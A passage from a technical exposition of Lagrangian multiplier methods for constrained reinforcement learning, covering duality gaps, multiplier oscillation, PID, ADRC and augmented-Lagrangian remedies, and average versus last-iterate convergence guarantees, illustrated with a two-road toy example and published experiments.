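This condition is hard to meet. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If steering left leads to the fast road, steering right leads to the slow one and driving straight leads into a hedge, a policy that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve cannot choose left 20% of the time and right 80% without often hitting the hedge.

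Their own experiment used a grid with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they solved the penalised problem exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy-gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and, according to their theory, would only get close to zero. They also grouped neighbouring squares and made the policy behave the same way throughout each group. Larger groups gave larger gaps, and with the largest groups the agent never learned to reach the goal.

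The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state problem with a positive gap, in which one transition probability can lie anywhere in an interval and both the return and the constraint use the worst case. The averaging argument fails because the policy that reproduces an average of two occupancy measures depends on the transition probabilities, so a single policy may not reproduce that average under all of them. Ma and colleagues add that multiplier methods could still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive.

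### Why fixed weights still miss the limit

Even when the gap is zero and the right penalty weight exists, it can be hard to find by trial. Achiam and colleagues tested three fixed weights on Ant-Circle, in which a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside an area narrower than the circle. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided costs but never learned to earn reward. CPO, which computes a new multiplier at every update, kept the cost close to the limit while still earning reward.

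The two-road example shows how such a jump can arise. A weight of 5.9 makes "always fast" the best policy, which incurs five times the allowed cost, and a weight of 6.1 makes "always slow" the best. No weight makes the best feasible policy the only optimal one. But in Ant-Circle, the cause may instead be that a heavy penalty early in training taught the robot to keep still before it had learned to run. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of the frontier's shape.

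The results of Spoor and colleagues show how hard it is to find a fixed multiplier that brings the cost close to the limit, even with a wide search. They tested four navigation tasks with two limits each, and the cost under the multiplier they selected exceeded the limit in four of the eight cases, though sometimes only slightly. On the circle task, the cost was less than half the limit both times, at 3.9 for a limit of 10 and 4.8 for a limit of 25.

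A good weight also does not carry over well from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments to find the largest value that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That value was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two of the robot environments and 30 in the other two. Part of the reason is that a multiplier converts cost into units of reward, so multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the optimal multiplier by ten.

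Outside reinforcement learning, a suitable penalty weight may not exist. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best achievable value is 0.8. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where cos x is 1. At a weight of exactly 1 these two points tie, so no weight selects the solution, which lies between them. The dual problem gives 0.4, half the true value. A constrained reinforcement learning agent avoids this problem because it can randomise between two policies, which makes the set of achievable trade-offs convex. A network limited to one setting of its parameters usually can't do this.

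### From the multiplier to a policy

A zero duality gap means that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, but computing the dual value still takes a lot of work. Finding D(λ) for a single λ requires training a policy to its optimum on the penalised reward. Practical methods therefore adjust λ while the policy is still learning.

Even if we knew λ\*, a policy that solves the penalised problem may not solve the constrained one. Spoor and colleagues write that solving the two problems is equivalent at the optimal multiplier, but this is true of the values and not always of the policies. On the two roads at λ = 6, L is 5.2 for every p, so "always fast" maximises the Lagrangian just as well as the best feasible policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that such ties also mean the dual function may have no well-defined gradient. In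 the table above, D has a sharp corner at its minimum.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that multiplier methods can fail to converge to an optimal policy for this reason, even though the gap is zero. A nearly optimal dual value doesn't guarantee a safe policy either. At λ = 5.99, the dual value is 5.208, within 0.01 of the optimum, but the only policy that attains it takes the fast road every time, at five times the allowed cost.

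## How the multiplier is updated and why it oscillates

Practical algorithms begin with a guess at λ and correct it after every batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a positive learning rate. The multiplier rises after a batch whose cost exceeds the limit and falls after one whose cost is below it. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost.

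This rule is gradient descent on the dual function D(λ). For a fixed policy, raising λ lowers the Lagrangian at the rate J_C − d. A small change in λ may also change the best policy, but because the old policy already maximised the Lagrangian, switching to the new one barely affects the Lagrangian's value (the envelope theorem). Where D is differentiable, its slope is therefore −(J_C − d), so measuring the current policy's cost is enough to find it.

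### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian combines this rule with PPO. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses a version of PPO-Lagrangian as its baseline, and a training round in that version goes as follows.

1. The agent runs its current policy for about 13,000 steps and stores each state, action, reward and cost.
2. The algorithm averages the total cost of the episodes that ended in the batch, takes this as J_C, and updates λ.
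3. Two critics, which are networks trained to predict V(s) and V_C(s), supply the reward advantage A and the cost advantage A_C of each action the agent took.
4. The algorithm takes eight PPO gradient steps, giving the reward surrogate a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost surrogate a weight of λ/(1 + λ). For small policy changes, this amounts to ordinary PPO with the advantage (A − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
5. It trains both critics on the new data and starts again.

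Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01, λ is 0.5 and the batch has an average cost of 60. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, to 0.85. Before the update, an action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 had a combined advantage of (2 − 1.5)/1.5 = 0.33. Afterwards it has (2 − 2.55)/1.85 = −0.30, so PPO now makes the action less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the policy step steady without changing which policy is best for a given λ. Otherwise, a multiplier of 99 would multiply the cost gradient by 99, and a single update could ruin the policy. Separate critics for reward and cost also help when λ changes, because their estimates can be recombined immediately with the new λ, whereas a single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date.

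The learning rate and starting value of λ still need tuning. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that large values of either can lead to low reward and small values can lead to constraint violations.

### Why the proofs need a slow multiplier

Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed an early algorithm of this kind using the envelope theorem and the theory of noisy algorithms whose parts learn at different speeds. An actor-critic algorithm uses a learned value estimate, the critic, to improve a learned policy, the actor. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, developed the first version that handles several constraints using approximating functions instead of exact tables.

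*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced the method of the same name (RCPO), which is the usual reference for neural networks. RCPO trains one critic on the penalised reward r − λc. Its convergence proof requires the learning rates of the policy (η_θ) and the multiplier (η_λ) to shrink over time, but slowly enough that each has an infinite sum, and requires the ratio η_λ/η_θ to tend to zero. Rates of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy at update k would meet these conditions. The multiplier's rate would then be about 6% of the policy's after 1,000 updates and 0.4% after a million.

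The ratio of the two learning rates matters because every change in λ changes the objective that the policy is maximising. If λ and the policy change at similar speeds, a convergence theorem for a fixed objective doesn't apply. If λ changes slowly enough, the proof can treat it as constant while the policy converges, and treat the policy as fully converged whenever λ changes, so that λ follows the gradient of the dual function. RCPO also has a critic, which it updates faster than both.

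Under these conditions, RCPO converges to a fixed point, and the policy there is feasible if every local minimum of the cost is feasible. A limit on motor torque might satisfy this assumption, since a robot can always use no torque. Tessler and colleagues note that if the assumption fails, the algorithm may settle on a policy that breaks the limit. The proof also pairs each λ with one limiting policy. In the two-road example, that policy jumps from "always fast" to "always slow" at λ = 6, so convergence of the multiplier alone would not determine which policy the traveller ends up with.

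In experiments with RCPO on six simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues limited average torque to 25% and set the multiplier's learning rate 600 times lower than the policy's, "to avoid oscillations". The critic's learning rate was half the policy's, although the theory requires it to be the highest of the three. Final torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% and slightly exceeded the limit on three robots. A fixed multiplier of 0.1 did about as well as RCPO on a four-legged robot, but on another robot it earned a reward of −0.4, compared with 1,547 for RCPO.

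The exception was a two-legged walker. RCPO finished with a reward of 592 and torque of 25.2%, whereas an agent with no penalty finished with 3,364 and 24.6%. The limit did not require that loss of reward, so the training must have caused it.

A slow multiplier also makes training less safe because, as Stooke and colleagues point out, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

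### A run on the two roads

We can count that delay in the two-road example. Suppose η = 1, λ starts at 0.1, and the traveller always switches at once to the best policy for the current λ. The fast road exceeds the limit by 0.8, so each fast round raises λ by 0.8, while each slow round lowers it by 0.2.

| Rounds | λ | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.1, 0.9, 1.7, … 5.7 | Always fast |
| 9–11 | 6.5, 6.3, 6.1 | Always slow |
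| 12 | 5.9 | Always fast |
| 13–16 | 6.7, 6.5, 6.3, 6.1 | Always slow |
| 17 | 5.9 | Always fast |

The first eight rounds all exceed the cost limit. From round 12 onwards, the run repeats a cycle of one fast choice and four slow ones. Over a cycle, the average cost is 0.2 and the average reward is 5.2. These averages exactly match the constrained optimum, but no single policy in the cycle achieves it. The fast choice has five times the allowed cost, and the slow choice earns a reward of only 4.

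Changing η does not stop the cycle. With η = 0.1, λ stays closer to 6, but the first violating stretch lasts 74 rounds. With η = 10, that stretch lasts one round. Both runs then settle into one fast round in every five, because λ can stay within bounds only if its rises and falls cancel.

The high learning rate looks best here because the traveller can change policy completely in one round. A neural network changes its policy only gradually, which produces a second kind of oscillation.

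### A mass on a spring

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived this second kind in 1988 for neural networks in general. They minimise a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. For a policy, x stands for the network's parameters, f for −J and g for J_C − d. An inequality limit behaves in the same way as long as λ stays above zero. Let both x and λ move continuously, with a dot for the rate of change:

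ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. Differentiating the first equation gives ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ − λ̇∇g, where ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. Substituting the second equation for λ̇ then gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The first term is acceleration, the middle one acts as friction, and the last is a force pulling x towards the limit. The total energy, ½|ẋ|² + ½αg², changes at the rate −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, this rate is negative whichever direction x moves in, so the system loses energy. Platt and Barr proved that it then settles on a point that satisfies the constraint, provided x and λ stay bounded.

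The two roads have no friction at all. Suppose the traveller adjusts p gradually along the gradient of the Lagrangian, which is 6 − λ. Then

ṗ = 6 − λ and λ̇ = α(p − 0.2), so p̈ = −α(p − 0.2).

As long as p stays between 0 and 1 and λ stays above zero, p oscillates around 0.2 indefinitely, with a period of 2π/√α. If p starts at 0.2 and λ starts 0.1 below its optimum, p moves up to 0.1 either side of 0.2 when α = 1, and up to 0.05 when α = 4. The oscillation is not damped because reward and cost are both linear in p, so their second derivatives are zero.

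Platt and Barr had the same problem when they used their method to recover a noisy code. The objective was linear, and the system oscillated without settling. Return and cost are also linear in the occupancy measure, but gradient steps update the network parameters, and the curvature with respect to those parameters can add or remove damping.

With steps of finite size, the order of the updates also matters. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, cite a result for problems that are linear in each variable separately, as the two-roads example is. The swings grow without limit if both variables update from each other's old values, but stay bounded if the variables take turns. The updates described above take turns, since the policy update uses the new λ. OmniSafe's documentation is inconsistent about the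 order. Its text puts the policy update first, but its list of function calls puts the multiplier update first.

### The update as integral control

Apart from the floor at zero, the standard rule makes λ equal to its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far. Engineers call this integral control because the correction depends on the accumulated error, and it typically responds late. λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when cost has come back down to the limit. By then the penalty is too strong, and cost falls well below the limit before λ can shrink.

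The peak in λ therefore lags the peak in cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues observed this in DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot with 12 joints presses buttons. They found oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the Lagrangian method as a remedy that comes after the violation.

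Momentum, the usual way to steady a gradient method, does not stop the oscillation. The multiplier update already depends too much on the past, and momentum increases that dependence by averaging recent gradients. Sohrabi and colleagues tuned several popular optimisers, including ones with momentum, on a classification problem with known optimal multipliers. Every optimiser oscillated and failed to converge.

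Sohrabi and colleagues also discuss dual restarts, an earlier remedy that resets λ to zero as soon as a constraint is strictly satisfied. They object that a constraint may be satisfied only briefly, or only because of noise. In the two-road example, a single slow round after eight fast ones would reset λ to zero, and the traveller would break the limit in eight of every nine rounds.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

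Stooke and colleagues replaced the standard rule with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a common design in industry. After each batch, it computes

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The three K's are fixed settings called gains. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the standard rule with learning rate K_I.

The proportional term K_P Δ responds to the present violation and disappears as soon as the violation does. For a gradually changing policy, it supplies friction. On the two roads, the equation becomes

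p̈ + K_P ṗ + K_I(p − 0.2) = 0,

and the swings die away. A gain of K_P = 2√K_I is just enough to remove them entirely. In the general equation, the proportional term adds K_P ∇g∇gᵀ to A. This matrix never removes friction, and it brakes movement only in directions that change the cost.

Proportional control can't work alone, because its penalty is zero at the limit. On the two roads, the policy would settle where K_P(p − 0.2) = 6. With K_P = 10, p would be 0.8, four times the limit, and even with K_P = 100, p would be 0.26. The integral term removes the remaining violation by growing until the policy meets the limit.

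The derivative term K_D ∂ responds to rising cost before cost reaches the limit. If cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, the standard rule lowers λ, but the derivative term adds 10K_D to it. Stooke and colleagues count only increases in cost so that the term never slows a fall. In the two-road equation, a derivative term adds inertia instead of friction, so cost rises more slowly and overshoots less, but the oscillation does not die out. Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may cause instability, and they smooth both it and the proportional term because measured costs are noisy.

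None of this would help the traveller who switches policy completely at each round, because damping can only slow a policy that passes through intermediate values. With K_P = K_I = 1, the first stretch of violations shrinks from eight rounds to seven, and the traveller soon returns to the cycle of one fast choice and four slow ones.

Neural network policies do pass through them, and the proportional term worked well in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. In DoggoButton1, a controller with K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0 oscillated at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and setting K_P to 1 damped the oscillations. In DoggoGoal2, where the same robot walks to goals among dense hazards, they kept the limit at 50 and varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Without a proportional term, raising K_I made the cost oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, consistent with the spring equation,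 but it also lowered the return. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, cost was steady for almost any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1.

In DoggoButton1, the agent lost reward at K_I = 0.1 because the cost weight λ/(1 + λ) swung between its extremes from one update to the next, so many updates served almost entirely to cut cost and did little for reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the weight was fairly steady, and the agent could improve its reward at every update.

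Across four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced cost regret at all but the highest values of K_I. In DoggoGoal2, it also reached combinations of high return and low regret that the standard rule did not reach at any setting. Each result is an average of only four runs, but the pattern held for three robots.

Sohrabi and colleagues dropped the derivative term and based the proportional term on a running average of violations. Their controller was the only method to reach the optimal multipliers on the classification problem. Their tests were outside reinforcement learning, so the results support the account of the dynamics more than any particular choice of gains for a robot.

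### Removing the units of reward

The optimal multiplier scales with the rewards, so their units affect how long the standard rule takes to reach it. If the rewards on the two roads are ten times larger, the rule with η = 1 needs 75 violating rounds instead of eight. Gains that work on one task can therefore fail on another that differs only in its reward units.

Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by

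β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖,

the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. At λ = 1, the two then have equal influence on the policy. On the two roads, where the gradients with respect to p are 6 and 1, β is 6 and the optimal multiplier becomes 1, whatever the units of reward.

In PointGoal1, the simplest goal task, multiplying rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10 changed learning dramatically without the correction and hardly at all with it. An alternative based on KL divergence, which compares how far a reward-only and a cost-only update would each move the policy, also worked but gave less uniform results.

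### The quadratic penalty

An older way to add friction is the augmented Lagrangian, which includes a penalty on the square of the violation. For an equality constraint, the function to maximise is

J − λ(J_C − d) − (c/2)(J_C − d)²

where c > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Platt and Barr used it to stop the oscillation in their decoding problem. A strength of 0.2 was enough for both problem sizes they tried, and anything from 0.02 to 2 worked. A quadratic penalty with no multiplier would leave some violation, for the same reason as proportional control.

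In continuous time, the proportional term used by Stooke and colleagues is equivalent to a quadratic penalty. The gradient of the penalty is c(J_C − d)∇J_C, so the total weight on cost is λ + c(J_C − d), which is an integral term plus a proportional term with K_P = c. Stooke and colleagues argue that their proportional term gives the same benefit more simply. The quadratic penalty adds c∇g∇gᵀ and cg∇²g to the friction matrix, and the second term can reduce friction. Their formula appears to have only the first term, but it also contains the second, as part of λ∇²g.

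A PID controller computes the weight once per batch and holds it fixed through all the gradient steps, whereas a quadratic penalty can change its weight during those steps as the estimated cost of the new policy changes. However, using the quadratic penalty requires modifying the policy's objective and relying on that estimate.

### Controllers that estimate the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, adapted a more elaborate controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything other than λ that changes the cost, including noise and the agent's pursuit of reward, as a single disturbance. A component called an observer continually estimates this disturbance, and the estimate helps to set λ.

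The controller also replaces the fixed limit d with a target r that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. For a policy with a cost of 60, a limit of 25 and a speed setting of 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50. Early violations are deliberate, because a sudden large penalty can cause overshoot later.

Writing e for the gap J_C − r, and combining the observer with the control rule, gives

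λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)e + (k₂ + ω)ė + ωk₁ × (accumulated e) − r̈

where k₁ and k₂ are gains and ω sets how fast the observer reacts. With a fixed target, this is exactly a PID controller, so PID is a special case. The formula also shows how little separates the two. For fixed gains, ADRC is a PID controller that follows a moving target, with a correction for the target's acceleration. Its other contribution is a rule for choosing ω. In a simplified model of training, Zhang and colleagues proved that above a certain ω, the disturbance estimate has less error than integral control at every frequency. The threshold depends on unknown properties of the task, which the algorithm estimates from recent costs.

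The experiments measured the share of training during which cost exceeded the limit, using a simulated racing car that drives to goals and another car that pushes an object. The TD3 algorithm reuses old data, unlike PPO and TRPO.

| Algorithm and task | Standard | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, racing car | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, racing car | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car | 75% | 73% | 71% |
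| TD3, pushing | 81% | 70% | 41% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate each time, though the margin varied widely, and even in its best result here it was over the limit for a third of training. Much of the gain comes from the moving target. In a separate set of PPO runs on the racing car, the violation rate was 33% with the full method, 65% without the moving target and 79% with PID. The rate also still depends on tuning, and increasing k₁ from 0.01 to 1 raised it from 20% to 70%.

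### A multiplier for every state

All these rules adjust a single multiplier, which suits a limit on average cost. A state-wise limit needs a separate multiplier for each state, and with continuous states there are infinitely many. Some algorithms therefore train a network λ(s) that outputs a multiplier for any state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the standard update makes such networks even less stable than a single multiplier.

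A network that represents the multiplier λ(s) generalises across states, so raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, it collects data elsewhere, and further training can erase the penalty where it is still needed. The policy may then return to the hazard. Gradient steps on the network's weights also change λ(s) by different amounts than the dual update would.

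Their method, ALaM, adds a quadratic penalty with strength ρ and trains the network by regression. Let F(s) be the expected future cost from state s under the current policy, which should be zero. The target for the network is

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and this target. The multiplier network updates only once every 200 policy steps, so the separation of speeds in the RCPO proof reappears here. If violations remain large, ρ increases by 1% at a time, up to a cap of 5.

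Costs are never negative, so F(s) can't fall below zero. With a limit of zero, the target would never be lower than the current multiplier, and penalties could never shrink. Zhang and colleagues instead allowed an expected cost of 0.1 in their experiments, to avoid overcautious policies.

The proof that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal assumes that the networks can fit every function exactly, and that return is concave and cost convex in the policy. Return is not concave even for the traveller with two forks in a row.

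The experiments are therefore more relevant to practice. On eight simulated tasks with five runs each, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost. A multiplier network trained in the standard way oscillated severely. Single multipliers with PID control or a quadratic penalty were steadier, but often had lower returns. When Zhang and colleagues kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but replaced the regression with gradient ascent, the oscillations increased, which suggests that the penalty alone is not enough to stabilise a multiplier network.

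The learned multipliers also made physical sense. In a navigation task, they increased around obstacles as the robot sped up, since it needed more room to brake. They fell inside the obstacles, because a faster robot leaves sooner. By contrast, the network trained the standard way rated almost the whole floor as dangerous at high speed.

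## Whether the final policy meets the limit

Multiplier methods produce a long sequence of policies, and users normally deploy the last one. Many convergence proofs bound the reward and the cost averaged over every policy in the sequence, so they do not cover the last policy on its own.

Averages are easy to control because of the way the multiplier changes. Since λ can't fall below zero, every update satisfies

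new λ ≥ old λ + η(J_C − d).

Adding up T of these inequalities and dividing by ηT gives

average of (J_C − d) ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT).

If λ stays bounded, the bound on the average excess shrinks towards zero as training continues, even if individual policies break the limit. In the two-road run with η = 1, λ never rises above 6.7, so after 1,000 rounds the average cost is at most 0.007 above the limit. The traveller still breaks the limit every fifth round, but the four slow rounds in between cancel the excess.

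Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of convergence in *ReLOAD*. A method has average-iterate convergence if the average of its first K policies and multipliers approaches an optimal pair as K grows. It has last-iterate convergence if the K-th policy and multiplier approach an optimal pair. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. In individual runs, the robot alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, and training often ended at one of these extremes. Learning curves averaged over several runs looked stable because the runs alternated at different times.

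### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues built a small example in which the last policy never settles. An agent moves between a base, R0, and two regions, R1 and R2. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise be at the base as much as possible. Under one optimal policy, the agent chooses between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. It then spends a third of its time in each state, which meets both requirements exactly.

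Now suppose a designer replaces the requirements with fixed multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂. Because the requirements are minimums, the multipliers act as bonuses. The agent earns 1 for a step at the base, λ₁ for a step in R1 and λ₂ for a step in R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves half the time for R1 and R2 when their requirements add up to two thirds. If the multipliers differ and the larger is above 1, the best policy stays permanently in the region with the larger multiplier and fails the other region's requirement.

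When both weights are 1, every step earns the same reward in every state, so every policy is optimal for those weights. These weights are the optimal multipliers, and the duality gap is zero, but knowing them does not narrow the search for a policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that policies commonly tie for the highest weighted reward, because the optimal policies of a constrained problem are often all random, and a random policy can maximise the weighted reward only if a deterministic policy does too.

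In one simulation, the agent followed the best policy for the current multipliers and updated them every ten steps. After nearly 1,000 updates, its probability of staying in R1 still jumped between 0 and 1. The agent never spent the right share of time in R1, a third, during any ten-step stretch, but it did on average over all stretches. With a primal-dual method, which changes the policy gradually, the policy was still switching after almost 400,000 updates. It also lagged behind the multipliers. In one switch, the policy changed about 8,000 updates after λ₁ passed 1, so λ₁ overshot further and the temporary violations were larger than with the first method.

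### Updating the multiplier during use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the switching. Their policy network takes the multipliers as an input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm draws states and multipliers at random, and any standard reinforcement learning method can train the network to maximise the reward weighted by those multipliers. The agent updates the multipliers only when the trained policy is in use. It starts with λ = 0, acts for a fixed number of steps, compares what it has collected with the requirements, and adjusts λ, which keeps track of how far it has fallen behind. It then carries on with the behaviour the network has learned for the new λ.

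They proved that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its average reward per step is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B is the largest possible gap between a single step's score on a requirement and the required level (2/3 in the monitoring problem). The proof assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a margin, that the network maximises the weighted reward for each λ, and that each stretch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's averages. Unlike a limit on expected cost, the guarantee applies to each run, provided the run is long enough.

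The larger test used a square floor with four regions and required the agent to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

The method requires the network to learn good behaviour for a whole range of multipliers and the deployed system to keep measuring its costs. The early steps can be unsafe because λ starts at zero and takes time to rise, as on the two roads. A smaller η improves the guarantee on reward but lengthens this phase. A better starting value for λ would shorten it, but the alternation between fast and slow trips would continue. The method therefore suits requirements on totals, such as coverage or wear, better than limits that must hold on every trip.

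### Mixing the stored policies

A simpler way to use an average guarantee is to save every policy from training and draw one at random. The expected reward and cost of this mixture policy are the averages over the saved policies, so the guarantee applies exactly to the mixture. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) analyses an algorithm that returns such a mixture. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by sampling every state-action pair equally often, then runs multiplier updates on the estimated model. The number of samples it needs to get within ε of the best reward and of every limit is proportional to 1/ε² and to the number of states, actions and limits.

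The safety of a mixture depends on how often the user draws a policy from it. Suppose the mixture contains the five policies of one two-road cycle. A traveller who draws again before each journey has an average cost of 0.2 over many journeys. But if a manufacturer draws one policy for each vehicle and installs it permanently, one vehicle in five always takes the fast road. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, and add that storing every policy takes a lot of memory.

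With a finite table of states, the designer can avoid the random draw by averaging the occupancy measures and deriving a single policy from the result. The designer cannot do this with neural networks, and Moskovitz and colleagues report that averaging the parameters of deep networks instead is ineffective. For example, for the traveller with two forks in a row, averaging the parameters of "always left" and "always right" gives half the return of drawing one of them at random.

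### How fast the averages converge

The standard average guarantee is for the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), which Dongsheng Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020. In the tabular case, the policy update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's value under the reward r − λc, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The multiplier λ follows the usual update rule. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022), an extended version of the 2020 paper, proves that after T updates the average loss of reward and the average violation are both at most a constant divided by √T, so guaranteeing an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many updates.

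The same rate holds for policies with adjustable parameters, apart from an error due to what the parameters cannot represent. The proof covers general smooth policies as well as log-linear ones, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities.

Guarantees are much weaker when safe episodes cannot cancel unsafe ones. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that learns the transition probabilities as it goes, with finitely many states and episodes of fixed length. For ordinary primal-dual methods, the signed sum of violations over K episodes grows at most like √K. The paper presents the first efficient primal-dual method proven to make cost regret, which counts only the violations, also grow more slowly than K. Its bound is proportional to K^0.93, so halving the bound on average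 violation per episode takes more than 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

The bound is weak, but it rules out endless oscillation. For any fixed amount, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by more than that amount must shrink to zero. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proved a √K bound without cancellation, but its algorithm needs far more computation. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid violations altogether, because an agent that knows nothing about an action must try it to find out whether it is unsafe.

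Müller and colleagues also ran simulations on a random problem with five states and five actions. The ordinary method kept breaking the limit throughout. Changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but not smaller. Their method damped the oscillations, but they had tuned its settings by hand. With the settings from the theorem, the benefit would have taken many more episodes to appear.

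### Making the last policy converge

Their method relies on regularisation, an approach they adapted from Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. Both methods add τ × (entropy + ½λ²) to the Lagrangian, where entropy measures how random the policy is and τ is a small positive number. The entropy term breaks ties between policies. The λ² term makes the multiplier leak a little at each update:

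λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d))

The two-road example shows what the leak does. For a gradually changing policy, and leaving the entropy term aside, the spring equation becomes

p̈ + ατṗ + α(p − 0.2 − 6τ) = 0.

The middle term acts as friction, so the swings die away, but p settles at 0.2 + 6τ, above the limit. With τ = 0.01 it settles at 0.26, the same violation as under proportional control with a gain of 100. With τ = 0.001 it settles at 0.206, but the friction is only a tenth as strong. Tightening the limit slightly can remove the remaining violation.

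This trade-off helps explain why the proven rates are slow. Ding and colleagues set τ in proportion to ε² and the learning rate in proportion to ε⁴, and need about 1/ε⁶ updates to bring the last policy within ε of the best reward and the limit. Their proof covers a single limit; Müller and colleagues extended the result to several, but need about 1/ε¹⁰ updates. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is a million updates for one limit and ten billion for several, compared with a hundred for NPG-PD's average guarantee.

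Optimistic gradients stop the oscillation without a leak. Each update replaces the current gradient g with 2g minus the previous gradient, which estimates the next gradient if the latest change continues. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. Ordinary gradient steps spiral away from the solution at x = y = 0, while optimistic steps spiral into it.

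Moskovitz and colleagues proved that making only one player optimistic is not always enough, and in the xy example the players keep circling. The convenient option of making only the multiplier optimistic and leaving the policy to a standard algorithm can therefore fail. The multiplier would then follow a proportional-integral controller with both gains equal to η. This doesn't rule out the controllers of Stooke and colleagues, because a proportional gain larger than η would damp the circling in the xy example.

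ReLOAD, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, makes both updates optimistic. Their convergence proof applies to occupancy measures and gives no rate for constrained problems in general. According to Müller and colleagues, the algorithm in the proof can't be run efficiently. The optimistic method of Ding and colleagues works on the policy directly. Each update shrinks the distance to the set of optimal solutions by a constant factor, so the number of updates grows only like the square of log(1/ε). However, the proof requires that all optimal policies visit the states equally often and that every state has some chance of being the starting state. The constant factor also depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily close to 1, so progress can be very slow.

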